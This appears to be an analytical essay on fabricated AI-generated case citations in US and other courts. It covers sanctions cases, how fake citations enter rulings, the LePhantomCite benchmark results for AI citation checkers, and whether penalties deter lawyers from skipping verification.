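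LawNext's *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) described one court decision as possibly the first to touch on whether lawyers have a duty to detect and report an opponent's fake citations. The Bloomberg Government opinion piece *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer’s Duty* (2025) called checking an opponent's citations "financial self-defense". That overstates the incentive, because each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers, so in most cases neither side has a fee award to lose.

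Other courts have since gone further in criticizing lawyers who miss an opponent's fabricated citations. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minneapolis judge called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's citations and said that responding to an argument includes a basic check of the cases behind it. The judge did not sanction that lawyer, who had cited nothing false himself. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* reports that a federal appeals court in Chicago and a federal trial court in Mississippi have also faulted lawyers for missing an opponent's fakes.

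Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the magazine that punishing lawyers whose own filings are accurate is "somewhat of a slippery slope". Rule 11 and the duty of candour concern what a lawyer presents to the court, and he argues that they should not apply to someone who presented nothing false. He accepts that a judge disappointed by a lawyer's lack of diligence may refuse the relief the lawyer requests. He adds that lawyers used to look up an opponent's citation only when it seemed odd or unusually important, and that this is no longer enough.

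Under the stricter expectation, a client who did nothing wrong pays for the additional checking, or loses a fee award because their lawyer skipped it. But even before AI, it was worth reading the cases an opponent relies on to find out whether they support the argument. A lawyer who reads them will also notice when one does not exist.

### When both sides miss it

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a lawyer from Louisiana was suing a Mississippi city over unpaid legal fees. In November 2025, the city asked for judgment without a trial and cited a nonexistent Mississippi decision, *Miller v. City of Greenville*. Withers's lawyers opposed the request without pointing this out, and cited two nonexistent decisions of their own. In a separate motion about fees, the city cited three more nonexistent decisions.

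In *Tom Withers, III v. City of Aberdeen*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, nobody on either side noticed any of the six fabricated citations. All four lawyers learned about them on 10 December, when the judge, who could not find the cases, ordered everyone to explain. The June 2026 sanctions order calls the situation "unusual".

The two sides had the opposed interests that the theory requires, and either would have gained by exposing the other. There is no sign that they kept quiet to protect themselves, because none of the lawyers knew that their own briefs contained fakes. Both sides had used software without checking the citations it produced. Kathleen Wilson, for Withers, had used a drafting program called First Drafts and said she did not know what a hallucinated case was, which the judge did not believe. Kathryn Williams, for the city, had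 used research software built for the states where her firm usually worked, which did not include Mississippi. She ignored her firm's written policy requiring lawyers to verify the software's output.

Each side also had a second lawyer who could have checked its citations. Wilson and Williams came from other states, so the court's rules required each to work with a Mississippi lawyer who would share responsibility for the case. Both local lawyers let their signatures go on the briefs without reviewing the citations. One of them, Mark McClinton, had not even known that the city's motions were being filed, although he had let Williams add his signature to earlier papers he had not read. Besides the author, one colleague and two opponents could have caught each fake before the judge did.

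Williams argued that her statements of the law were correct even though the cases she cited were fake. The judge dismissed this as irrelevant, borrowing another court's phrase, "stroke of pure luck". But it helps explain why nobody noticed the fake cases, since an opponent has no reason to object to a familiar and correct rule.

The judge fined Williams $3,500 and Wilson $2,500, barred both from appearing in new cases in the district for two years, and fined the local lawyers $1,000 each. She removed all four from the case, and both clients had 60 days to find new lawyers. The March trial had already been cancelled. Wilson had filed more invented authorities in a Louisiana bankruptcy court two months after apologising at the hearing.

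### How false citations get into rulings

American judges often ask one side's lawyer to draft a decision for the judge to sign. This saves time, but it lets a fake citation pass from a brief into a court order.

The dog custody case of *Campos & Munoz* shows each step. The State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?* reproduces the appeals court's opinion of March 2026. Joan Pablo Torres Campos wanted shared custody of Kyra, a dog that had stayed with his former partner, Leslie Munoz. A friend sent Munoz a Reddit article on pet custody by a blogger called Sassafras Patterdale. The article described *Marriage of Twigg*, a case that does not exist, as a "watershed" decision of the California Supreme Court. The citation leads to a criminal case.

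Munoz cited a fabricated case, *Twigg*, in a sworn declaration. Her lawyer and cousin, Roxanne Bonar, cited it in a letter along with a second fake, *Marriage of Teegarden*. Torres's lawyer answered the declaration without commenting on *Twigg*. Torres lost, and the court told his lawyer to draft the order. The draft cited both fake cases as authority for the ruling against Torres, and the court approved it.

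Bonar repeated the fabricated citations on appeal. When Torres's side finally said that they were invented, she called the accusation "entirely unfounded" and supplied further publication details for *Twigg*, which were also false. She later said she had assumed the citations "had already been vetted" because they were in the lower court's record. This process gets its name from Mixon's *Citation Laundering* (2026). A citation that has appeared in a court order looks safer than one in a brief, even if nobody has checked it.

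The appeals court agreed that the lower court had been wrong to rely on fictitious cases, but it left the order in place. Torres had forfeited the objection because his own lawyer had drafted the order and raised no concern. This consequence was harsher than in *Noland*, where the opponents lost only their claim to fees. The court also sanctioned Bonar, and it later added a note saying that judges and their staff should verify the citations in proposed orders even if they do not use AI themselves.

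More was at stake in *Payne v. State*, in which the Georgia Supreme Court suspended a prosecutor from appearing before it. Hannah Payne, who is serving a life sentence for murder, had asked for a new trial. The prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, opposed the request with an AI-assisted brief and then prepared the order denying it, which the trial court issued in September 2025. Nine of the order's citations were to cases that did not exist or did not support the point, according to the Supreme Court's opinion, published on FindLaw as *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*.

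At the hearing in March, Chief Justice Nels Peterson questioned the prosecutor about the nonexistent cases (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). She said she did not believe they had been in her version of the order, and that the order had been revised. A week after the court demanded a written explanation, she admitted using AI for both the briefs and the draft order without verifying the citations. She identified 12 more cases in her trial-court filings that did not support her points and withdrew nine authorities from her brief to the Supreme Court.

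The justices sent the case back for a new order and told the trial court not to let either side's lawyers write it. They said the misconduct had sidetracked them from considering whether Payne deserved a new trial, so Payne had to wait longer for an answer because of the other side's error.

Decision-makers can also introduce the error themselves. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers in the cases pointed out misquotations and other mistakes. In letters that Senator Charles Grassley released that October, Neals attributed the errors to an intern's use of ChatGPT, and Wingate to a law clerk's use of Perplexity, an AI search engine. The lawyers who complained were on the losing side, so they had a strong reason to read the rulings closely, and they could compare them with briefs they already knew.

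The Québec arbitrator whose award a court annulled in April 2026 had also relied on authorities that did not exist. Legal errors are harder to correct in arbitration because the losing party usually cannot appeal them. Someone has to notice the fabrication and then persuade a court that it is serious enough to annul the whole award.

### Cases without an able opponent

Opposing parties can catch fabricated citations only if they can check them, and self-represented litigants often cannot. A tenant without a lawyer who receives a landlord's brief with ten citations may have no practical way to tell which are real, and may assume they all are because a lawyer wrote the brief.

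Differences in who can check a citation probably distort the recorded cases. A company's lawyers can look up a fake citation filed by a self-represented litigant, but if they file one against that litigant, often only the court can catch it. Lawyers may therefore account for a larger share of the unnoticed cases than of the known ones. If neither side has a lawyer, as is common in family and housing disputes, the judge is the only person in the courtroom trained to check citations.

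When a defendant never responds, the court can enter a default judgment, and only the court reads the plaintiff's legal argument. A defendant who later asks to reopen the case may discover a fake citation, but many never ask.

One-sided applications have the same weakness for a shorter time. For example, a party may ask a judge to freeze a bank account before the account holder hears of it and can move the money. Under the American Bar Association's model rule on candour, lawyers in this position must also tell the judge all the material facts they know, including unfavourable ones. This duty helps against concealment but does little about a fake precedent that the lawyer believes is real. The account holder can challenge the order, but only after the account is frozen.

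Where no opponent can check a citation, the remaining safeguard is the sceptical decision-maker whom Milgrom and Roberts describe. A judge can treat a citation as unproved until the filer produces the decision, much as a car buyer treats missing service records as bad news. Judges can look up the law without breaching their neutral role, although investigating the facts would breach it. They can also leave the work to the filer by ordering copies of the cited cases.

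Whether an order to produce a cited case exposes a fabrication depends on how the judge words it. In *Mata* the lawyers answered a demand for copies with opinions that ChatGPT had written. In *Campos & Munoz* the appeals court asked Bonar for a copy of *Twigg* from an official reporter. No chatbot could supply that, and she admitted for the first time that the case did not exist.

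## How well can software check citations?

Ordering a copy is a way to check one suspicious case. Software could check every citation in a brief before anyone becomes suspicious, but how well it works depends on the type of error.

### From database lookup to legal judgment

The table lists the five kinds of error that Liu and colleagues identified, roughly from easiest to hardest to check. Three of the examples come from real filings. The researchers created the other two, the wrong page and the misrepresented holding, for their tests.

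| Error | Example | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | A self-represented plaintiff in Nevada cited *Graham v. Nyquist* (1974) | An index of cases |
| Mismatched case name | A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | An index that links names to citations |
| Wrong pinpoint page | Page 511 instead of page 514 | The decision, with its printed page numbers |
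| Altered quotation | A plaintiff in Colorado attributed to *Chambers v. NASCO* a statement about courts' powers that the decision does not contain | The text of the decision |
| Misrepresented holding | A point about certain rules became a point about "any private policies" | The text of the decision and legal judgment |

To check whether a case exists, a program extracts the volume, reporter and page from the citation and looks them up in an index. The citation is suspect if the index returns nothing. Otherwise, the program compares the case names. None of this requires understanding the law. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson explain in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that checking for the other three errors requires access to the decision itself. Once the program has the text, a simple search can still check whether a quotation appears in it.

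A holding, meaning what the court decided on a legal question, is much harder to check. In the last example, the original brief cited a case for the point that certain rules cannot support a claim for retaliatory discharge. The altered version extends this to any private policy under Kansas law. The citation and much of the wording are the same, so a checker has to work out which question the court decided and how broadly its answer applies. Even experts sometimes disagree on this. When a second expert reviewed 40 of the researchers' misrepresentation labels, the two agreed on 95% and considered the rest borderline.

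A citation can pass all five checks and still mislead the judge, because a later court may have overturned the decision. Legal publishers sell tools called citators that track this. Hicks writes that the Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs CourtListener, is building a free one.

### The LePhantomCite benchmark

Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 short texts, to measure how well AI can find these errors. They took 1,000 of the texts from 245 briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots, and planted errors in half of those 1,000.

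To create a nonexistent citation, the researchers combined an invented reporter with a random volume and page. To create a mismatch, they replaced a case's name or citation with that of another real case. They made each of these two changes throughout a brief, so that a correct mention elsewhere would not reveal the error. To create a wrong pinpoint page, they substituted an earlier page of the same decision. They used a language model to replace one or two words of a quotation with synonyms and to rewrite holdings so that they were wrong. The other 300 texts are descriptions of holdings, written by language models for an earlier study. The researchers checked each description on Westlaw and found only 42 correct.

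They tested five models: OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and three that anyone can download (GPT-OSS 120B, Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3-8B). Each model worked as a search agent, choosing its own next step. It could look up a citation on CourtListener, search CourtListener or the web by keyword, open a decision, search or read its text, take notes, or reason. After each step, it updated a written list of which citations, quotations and holdings were correct, false or still unchecked. It had at most 30 steps per text. GPT-5 used 15.3 on average, although the median text contained only two citations.

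The researchers also ran Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model, in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program. The table gives the results, in per cent, on the 390 texts they had set aside for testing.

| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3.6-27B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3-8B | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: nonexistent case | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 83.9 | 58.1 | 93.5 |
| Recall: mismatched name | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 84.2 | 49.1 | 83.8 |
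| Recall: wrong page | 52.8 | 18.9 | 50.9 | 26.4 | 18.9 | 3.6 |
| Recall: altered quotation | 95.2 | 78.6 | 64.3 | 42.9 | 31.0 | 71.7 |
| Recall: misrepresented holding | 83.2 | 60.3 | 48.9 | 51.1 | 45.8 | 66.4 |
| Recall: all errors | 84.4 | 66.9 | 65.0 | 55.1 | 41.1 | 62.8 |
| Precision | 40.8 | 16.9 | 28.9 | 21.1 | 12.0 | 76.1 |
| F1 score | 55.0 | 27.0 | 40.0 | 30.5 | 18.6 | 68.8 |

Recall is the share of the errors that a model found, and precision is the share of its warnings that were correct. The F1 score combines them into one number, which is high only if both are high:

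F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Liu and colleagues' summary gives GPT-5's recall (84.4%) and F1 score (55.0%) but leaves out its precision. Solving the formula for precision gives

precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 / (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 0.41,

which matches the 40.8% in the table. About 59% of GPT-5's warnings were therefore false alarms. These percentages count flagged passages, such as a case name, a quotation or a sentence about a holding, so they do not translate directly into a share of citations or briefs.

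The recall figures imply that the test texts contained 314 false passages, of which GPT-5 found 265. At 41% precision, it must have raised about 650 warnings. About 385 of these were false alarms, or roughly one per text. Claude found about 197 of the false passages and raised only about 60 false alarms. GPT-5 thus caught about 68 more errors but also raised more than 300 additional false alarms. Which model is better depends on how much work a false alarm causes and how much harm a missed error does.

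Searching mainly improved recall. Without the search tools, GPT-5 found 58.2% of the errors, and its precision was 36.9%. Searching did not help much with pinpoint pages, because many page numbers are available only on Westlaw and Lexis. About a fifth of the decisions the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. GPT-5's 52.8% for wrong pages is also unstable, since Liu and colleagues earlier reported 18.2%.

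Real briefs may be harder to check than these excerpts. The longest brief in the collection has 193 pages and more than 1,000 citations, and the agent sometimes struggled even with short texts. More than a third of GPT-5's misses happened because it ran out of steps, often after repeating searches that had already failed. Another 31% came from errors such as stopping early or giving an answer in the wrong format. The planted nonexistent cases were also unusually easy to spot because their citations named reporters that don't exist. Chatbots tend to name real reporters when they invent cases, as in the *Miller* citation in *Mata*.

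The GPT-5 version in the test dates from August 2025, and OpenAI had reached GPT-6 by autumn 2026, so current models may do better. More recent tests of checking tools don't settle the question. In *Solving Hallucinations with LOIS*, the legal software company Filevine ran its own tool on filings that courts had already criticised. Filevine could measure whether the tool found the citations that a judge had named, but it acknowledges that calculating a miss rate would require filings in which someone has marked every error.

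### False alarms when few citations are false

About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite contain an error, far more than in ordinary briefs. When errors are rarer, a smaller share of a checker's warnings will be correct, even if the checker is equally accurate. As a made-up example, suppose a checker finds 84% of false citations and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. If 250 out of 1,000 citations were false, it would flag 210 false ones and 75 good ones, and 74% of its warnings would be correct. If only 20 were false, it would flag about 17 false ones and 98 good ones, and only 15% of its warnings would be correct.

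A lawyer might still find this checker useful when only 20 of the 1,000 citations are false. The lawyer would look up the 115 flagged citations instead of all 1,000, and only about three of the 885 unflagged citations would be false. But after dismissing dozens of false alarms, the lawyer may also dismiss a correct warning.

A false-alarm rate of 10% is realistic for a program that flags every citation it can't find in a database. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 different citations from their pre-ChatGPT briefs and could not find 2,854 of them, about 10%, on CourtListener. Nearly all the missing citations were presumably genuine, and most used Westlaw's or Lexis's own numbering. If such gaps occurred at random, a brief with 30 genuine citations would have a 96% chance of at least one false alarm.

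Stronger models handle gaps in the database better. Of the 132 genuine citations in the test texts that were missing from CourtListener, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% as false and GPT-5 flagged 25%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 in other ways, for instance by finding another decision that cited the same case. But the 25% it flagged amounts to only 33 of its roughly 385 false alarms, so a more complete database would probably not be enough to make its warnings reliable.

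More than ten of GPT-5's apparent false alarms turned out to be real mistakes, such as "216 F.3d 659" for "276 F.3d 659", and the researchers corrected their answer key. Lawyers had made these mistakes before chatbots existed, so a correct warning does not prove that someone used AI.

### Recognising that no authority fits

A checker also has to recognise when none of the available authorities supports a point. In Demir's multiple-choice test of this, the six text-generating models often picked a wrong description of a case when none of the options was right. Demir also tested four "decision models", a type of AI model introduced in September 2026 that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text.

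Jev, the most cautious of these, chose a wrong description in 30% of the questions that had no correct description, compared with 38% for the best text-generating model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Jev also answered "none" in 26% of the questions that did have a correct description, while every text-generating model did so in fewer than 8%.

Demir then counted Gemini's answer only if a second decision model, Perplexity's pplx-decider, agreed. A person would review the other answers. The results cover 3,720 questions, some with a right description and some without.

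| Share of questions | Gemini alone | Gemini and pplx-decider |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong citation | 18.4% | 9.4% |
| Unnecessary review | 3.0% | 12.7% |
| Correct answer | 78.5% | 78.0% |

The second model prevents 9.0 wrong citations per 100 questions but adds 9.7 unnecessary reviews. Leaving aside its cost, it is worth using if a wrong citation does at least 1.1 times as much harm as an unnecessary review. It costs about 1% of what Gemini does. The real ratio of harms is probably much higher, because a review takes a lawyer the time to look something up, while a wrong citation can lead to a sanction. Demir knows of no measurement of this ratio and argues that the lawyer or firm, not the vendor, should decide how cautious a tool is.

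The models in this test were given the passage citing a case but not the decision itself, so they had to infer from context what the case was about. A checker with access to the decision has more information to work with.

### Who has access to the decisions

American court decisions are in the public domain, but no free service has all of them. CourtListener's free Citation Lookup shows whether a case exists and where to read it. Hicks explains that it looks up one citation at a time, so it checks only the first in a longer passage. Software developers can check a whole brief at once against more than 18 million citations.

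A self-represented litigant who finds the case can read the decision, which helps, but judging whether the decision supports the argument is still hard without legal training.

Commercial tools do not fully solve the access problem. ABA Journal's survey of citation checkers describes two that come with paid subscriptions to drafting software. One of them, Clearbrief, also checks quotations and whether a case supports the point it is cited for. According to LawNext's *Clearbrief launches cite check report* (2025), users can upload a copy of a decision that is available only through a service such as Westlaw, but they must be able to get the copy themselves.

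Students at Georgia Tech built an open-source checker that may offer a free alternative. It looks for nonexistent cases and unsupported points. They tested it on 26 court filings that contained false citations, and it took about eight minutes per document. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) does not report how many errors the checker found or how many false alarms it raised.

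Open-source checkers cannot use even Canada's free legal database, CanLII, because it does not allow automated access by AI agents. Liu and colleagues warn that if courts keep raising penalties without improving access, self-represented litigants may stop using AI, and hiring a lawyer may become cheaper and less risky than going to court alone.

An article in the National Law Review proposes requiring litigants to link every citation to a legal database or an official website. Filers would discover that a case did not exist when they looked for its link, and judges could open a real case with a click. But the link would not show whether the case supports the argument, and a Westlaw link is of little use to an opponent without a subscription.

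### Automatic checks by courts

The Washington Times (2025) reported that in July 2025 a federal court in Washington searched for a cited case on Westlaw and in its own electronic docketing system and found nothing. Software could run a similar search on every brief as it arrives. Liu and colleagues suggest that courts try this, and mention that Los Angeles County and Stanford have introduced AI tools to screen default judgments for defects. A system that Texas has considered would be a suitable place for such a check. In *Tyler's CSI Solution Demo* (2023), a demonstration by Tyler Technologies for a state committee, the software took new filings from the electronic queue, identified the type of document and compared it with the data the filer had entered, but it did not check citations.

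Vendors now offer citation checks to courts. IT Brief UK reports that BriefCatch is making its checker available to its federal and state court clients, but the company's chief executive described courts running filed briefs through it as a future use. It is unclear whether any court checks every filing automatically, and none seems to have published results.

There also seems to be no settled rule on who is responsible for a wrong flag. eCourtDate's *AI Detection*, another product for courts, has a person confirm or dismiss each flag and records the decision. If that person wrongly confirms a flag, the mistake is the court's, but the filer has to prove that the case is real. That may be impossible without a Westlaw subscription, so automatically rejecting flagged filings would be especially unfair to people without lawyers.

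Under Rule 11, the filer remains responsible for any fabrication the software misses. A clean software report also may not satisfy a court's filing rules. The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit now requires human review of every filing that uses AI, according to *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026).

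## Do penalties deter fabricated citations?

Making filers responsible for their citations helps only if they would rather check than risk a penalty. The standard economic model of deterrence, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker in the 1960s, treats this as a comparison of costs. A filer who cares only about money checks the citations if

c < p × S

where c is the cost of checking, p is the probability of a penalty for someone who doesn't check, and S is the size of the penalty.

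### A worked example

Suppose a brief has 30 citations, each takes five minutes to look up, and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. Checking the brief takes two and a half hours and costs $750. If the penalty is $5,000, as in *Mata*, checking pays only if the chance of being caught exceeds 15% (750 / 5,000).

A lawyer is penalized only if the brief contains a fake citation, someone notices it, and the judge imposes the penalty. At GPT-5.1's error rate in the drafting test by Liu and colleagues, a brief with 30 citations has an 87% chance of containing a fake. Checking is then worthwhile if a fake has more than a 17% chance of leading to a penalty. With the best GPT-4o version, the brief has a 31% chance of containing a fake, and that threshold rises to 48%. A fixed fine therefore gives lawyers less reason to check as models fabricate fewer citations.

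Cheaper checking has the same effect as a larger fine. If software cut the cost from $750 to $75, the threshold would fall from 15% to 1.5%, just as it would if the court raised the fine to $50,000. Who pays for the time also matters, because a lawyer who bills by the hour may be able to charge the client for checking, while one who works for a fixed fee or a share of the winnings can't.

### Ignorance and the risk of suspension

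The model assumes that filers know the risk. A lawyer who thinks ChatGPT is a search engine, as Schwartz did in *Mata*, sees no chance that a citation is fake and so expects no penalty. A $50,000 fine gives that lawyer no more reason to check than a $5,000 fine does.

Another lawyer may have heard of hallucinations but trust an expensive legal product, and so put the chance of a penalty at 0.5%. The expected cost of a $5,000 fine is then $25. Only a penalty above $150,000 would justify spending $750 to check the citations.

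A suspension can cost that much. If a lawyer would lose $150,000 in income from a year's suspension, avoiding even a 0.5% chance of it is worth $750. But most lawyers who get caught keep their licences. If one in 50 were suspended for a year, suspensions would add an average of $3,000 to the $5,000 fine, and the threshold would fall from 15% to about 9%.

Lawyers who don't know that AI tools invent cases can still learn of the risk from news about a colleague's fine. Some judges also tell lawyers to inform others. In January 2026 a federal judge in Florida ordered a lawyer to pay $7,000 in costs and to speak to bar associations or law students about the experience, according to Charlotin. A judge in California told another lawyer to have staff read the transcript of the hearing where the problem came up.

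### What courts impose

Many lawyers who get caught pay nothing. A copy of Charlotin's database from late January 2026 lists 50 decisions from the preceding two weeks, 21 of them about lawyers other than prosecutors. Courts ordered only two of those 21 lawyers to pay money. Five received warnings, and one of those five also had to hire local counsel. The database lists no sanction for another four. Other judges referred lawyers to the bar, told them to inform their clients, struck a brief or dismissed a claim. Two judges had so far only ordered the lawyer to explain, so more fines may have followed.

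If two in 21 is the typical rate of fines among lawyers who are caught, and each fine is $5,000, even a lawyer who is certain to be caught faces an expected fine of about $480. That is less than the $750 cost of the check, so any deterrent effect on lawyers must come largely from other consequences.

Courts often combine small fines with more serious penalties. In November 2025, a federal magistrate judge in California fined a lawyer $250 over a motion to approve a wage settlement, struck the motion without leave to refile it, and referred the lawyer to the court's conduct committee (Maatman, Noelle and Underwood, *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement*, 2026). The Tenth Circuit fined a Maryland lawyer $1,000 over a brief in her own discrimination suit against Frontier Airlines and sent its ruling to the state's disciplinary authorities (Bloomberg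 Government, *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors*, 2026). In Pennsylvania, a lawyer who had cited eight fake cases had to pay $4,000 and, with local counsel, send the ruling to various interested parties (Mealey's, *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites*, 2026).

Other courts impose only a modest fine. In *Cojom v. Roblen* (2025), a lawyer in the District of Connecticut filed a brief with fabricated citations from Descrybe.AI, a legal research tool. The court fined the lawyer, who was remorseful, $500, even though the fake citations could have misled an opponent who had no lawyer, according to Sawicki (2025), in *Conn. Atty Fined $500 For AI-Generated Errors In Wage Suit*.

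At the high end, the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, ordered two lawyers to pay more than $100,000 in sanctions in early 2026. The law firm Dinsmore's *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals* describes these as the highest sanctions the firm had seen for hallucinated citations. The case, *Whiting v. City of Athens*, involved more than 24 fake citations, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*. In Canada, a lawyer had to pay $31,150 in costs to Ontario's legal regulator. An expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) called this the highest figure from any Canadian court or tribunal.

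The table applies the $750 example to these American fines, counting only the money.

| Fine | Case | Checking pays if the chance of being caught exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $250 | California wage settlement | Never pays |
| $500 | *Cojom v. Roblen* | Never pays |
| $1,000 | Frontier Airlines appeal | 75% |
| $4,000 | Pennsylvania motion | 19% |
| $5,000 | *Mata v. Avianca* | 15% |
| Over $100,000 | *Whiting v. City of Athens* | Less than 1% |

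The heaviest sanctions often fall on the client. In *Flycatcher*, Affable lost by default because of Feldman's citations, and both clients in *Withers* had to find new lawyers. These outcomes deter a lawyer only to the extent that the lawyer cares about the client or fears losing the client's business or being sued for malpractice.

### Ohio's suspension and Delaware's fines

On 24 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer, in part for citing four cases that AI had invented. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that Wilson was representing a security company in a lawsuit against the city of Cleveland. In 2025 the city told the federal court that four cases in her brief did not exist and that some of her quotations did not appear in the decisions she cited.

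The judge gave her until September to file copies of the four cases or explain why she couldn't. She filed 1,395 pages of case law and said they contained every case in her brief, but the four were missing. At a contempt hearing, she first refused to admit that the four cases didn't exist and handed over three others with different years, different courts or slightly different names. She acknowledged using AI only when the judge asked. The judge also found that she had misrepresented seven real cases.

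In October 2025 the judge ordered Wilson to pay $7,500 within 30 days. She agreed to pay $250 a month, which would have taken two and a half years, but had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026.

The Ohio lawyer's indefinite suspension covered much more than fake citations. The local bar association's complaint involved five client matters. In one, a couple with a roofing dispute had won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her. She owed more than $647,000 in all, and the AI penalty was about 1% of that. The opinion lists five aggravating factors, including a dishonest or selfish motive and harm to vulnerable victims (Kasler, 2026, *The Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspends a lawyer for citing fake cases*). The case therefore provides little evidence about the risk of suspension for a lawyer with a clean record who cites four fake cases and promptly admits it.

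Wilson's case shows that fines have little force against someone who can't or won't pay. A suspension takes effect without the lawyer's cooperation, and it protects clients and courts from that lawyer even if it deters nobody else.

The Delaware order from the same month concerns a lawyer who signs someone else's work. Law360 reports that the magistrate judge found all three lawyers behind the brief had violated professional conduct rules, but imposed the $3,000 sanctions on only two. The judge spared the local counsel, who had seen the brief late and took responsibility anyway. But in *Withers*, the two local lawyers had to pay $1,000 each.

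Sparing the local lawyer, who had little time and made no excuses, seems fair. But local counsel provides a second check on a brief, and a lawyer who expects an apology to be enough to avoid a penalty has less reason to insist on seeing the brief a day earlier.

### What a confession is worth

In early 2026, two federal appeals courts explained their reasoning on whether penalties deter fabricated citations. In the first case, *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Chief Judge Elrod, 2026), a lower court had ordered a lawyer and his firm to pay about $33,000 in fees for bringing a baseless lawsuit. His colleague Heather Hersh signed the reply brief in their appeal. The brief, which argued about the law of sanctions, contained 16 fabricated quotations, many of them on that subject, and five other serious misstatements. It also falsely claimed that the other side had never served a formal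 Rule 11 motion.

The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, asked Hersh to explain. She answered that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases" and did not mention AI. When the judges asked which versions, she named six services, two of which were generative AI products. The judges checked the case summaries on the services that had them and found none of the false quotations. Hersh then admitted using AI. She said she had used it only to organise her arguments and shorten paragraphs, but the judges did not believe her.

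The Fifth Circuit fined Hersh $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had accepted responsibility. An earlier case in the same court had suggested that an admonition may be enough for an unintentional first offence if the lawyer has already apologised, but Hersh's evasions ruled that out. The firm had won its appeal the month before, when the court threw out the $33,000 order for other reasons.

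In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), the lawyer, Steven Howe, confessed straight away. He was representing John Farris at public expense in Farris's appeal against his prison sentence. The judges grew suspicious when they saw that the file name of Howe's main brief was "CoCounsel Skill Results", after Westlaw's AI product. They found three invented quotations attributed to real authorities. The brief also said that an earlier ruling had reversed a sentence increase for a defendant's leadership role, when the ruling had upheld the increase.

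Howe admitted that a staff member had used CoCounsel to produce a first draft, that he had worked on it for six hours, and that he had not properly verified it. He had never been disciplined in 40 years. The judges thanked him for his candour, then denied him any pay for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. They pointed to the work he had caused the court and the delay for Farris, whose new lawyer would have to start the briefs again. They also said that citing real cases did not excuse him.

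Howe, who was candid and had a clean record, arguably fared worse than the evasive lawyer. This is partly because Howe was representing a criminal defendant at public expense, so the court could withhold fees and had a client to protect. But a lawyer who has just discovered a fake citation in a filed brief would have trouble telling from these rulings how much confessing would help.

In the deterrence model, leniency also has a drawback, because a discount for confessing lowers the expected penalty for not checking citations. In return, it spares the court and the opponent months of arguing over where the citations came from. The discount makes most sense for someone who confesses before anyone else notices, because that also corrects a fake that might otherwise have gone undetected.

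Judges seem to punish defiance. According to Dinsmore, the *Whiting* lawyers disputed the court clerk's authority to demand an explanation when they could have withdrawn the citations. A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, and Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that he was fined and referred to the bar.

### Have the penalties failed?

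Several courts think that light penalties have not deterred fabricated citations. Liu and colleagues cite 2025 rulings from Indiana and Virginia in which judges raised sanctions because "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct." In *Fletcher*, Elrod called hallucinated citations "a problem that is getting worse—not better" and listed 11 lower-court rulings about lawyers in the circuit, ten of them from 2025 or 2026. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit decided not to require certificates about AI use, partly because it thought existing rules were enough to deter misuse. Elrod still considers those rules adequate, apparently meaning that they give judges enough power, since she does not suggest that they have reduced the number of cases.

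But judges see only the lawyers whom earlier penalties failed to deter. Lawyers who read about *Mata* and started checking their citations don't appear in sanctions orders.

The rising count doesn't show whether penalties deter fabrication either, because AI use has risen too and nobody can observe how many fabrications there would have been without sanctions. The decline during 2026 followed some of the heaviest fines, but this doesn't prove that penalties work. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools.

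*Mata*, the obvious order to use for a before-and-after comparison, came only seven months after ChatGPT's release, so there is hardly any "before" to compare with the steep rise in recorded cases that followed. Judges, at least, know the order well, since other courts had cited it 289 times by June 2026, according to a Lexis count reported by UNC Law Library.

Repeat offenders offer more direct evidence because they had already been caught. In June 2025 a magistrate judge in Texas found that Hersh had acted recklessly in another case, though *Fletcher* does not say that AI was involved. The judge imposed no fine, trusted that she had learned her lesson, and warned that similar conduct would probably cost her money. She filed the *Fletcher* reply brief about three months later.

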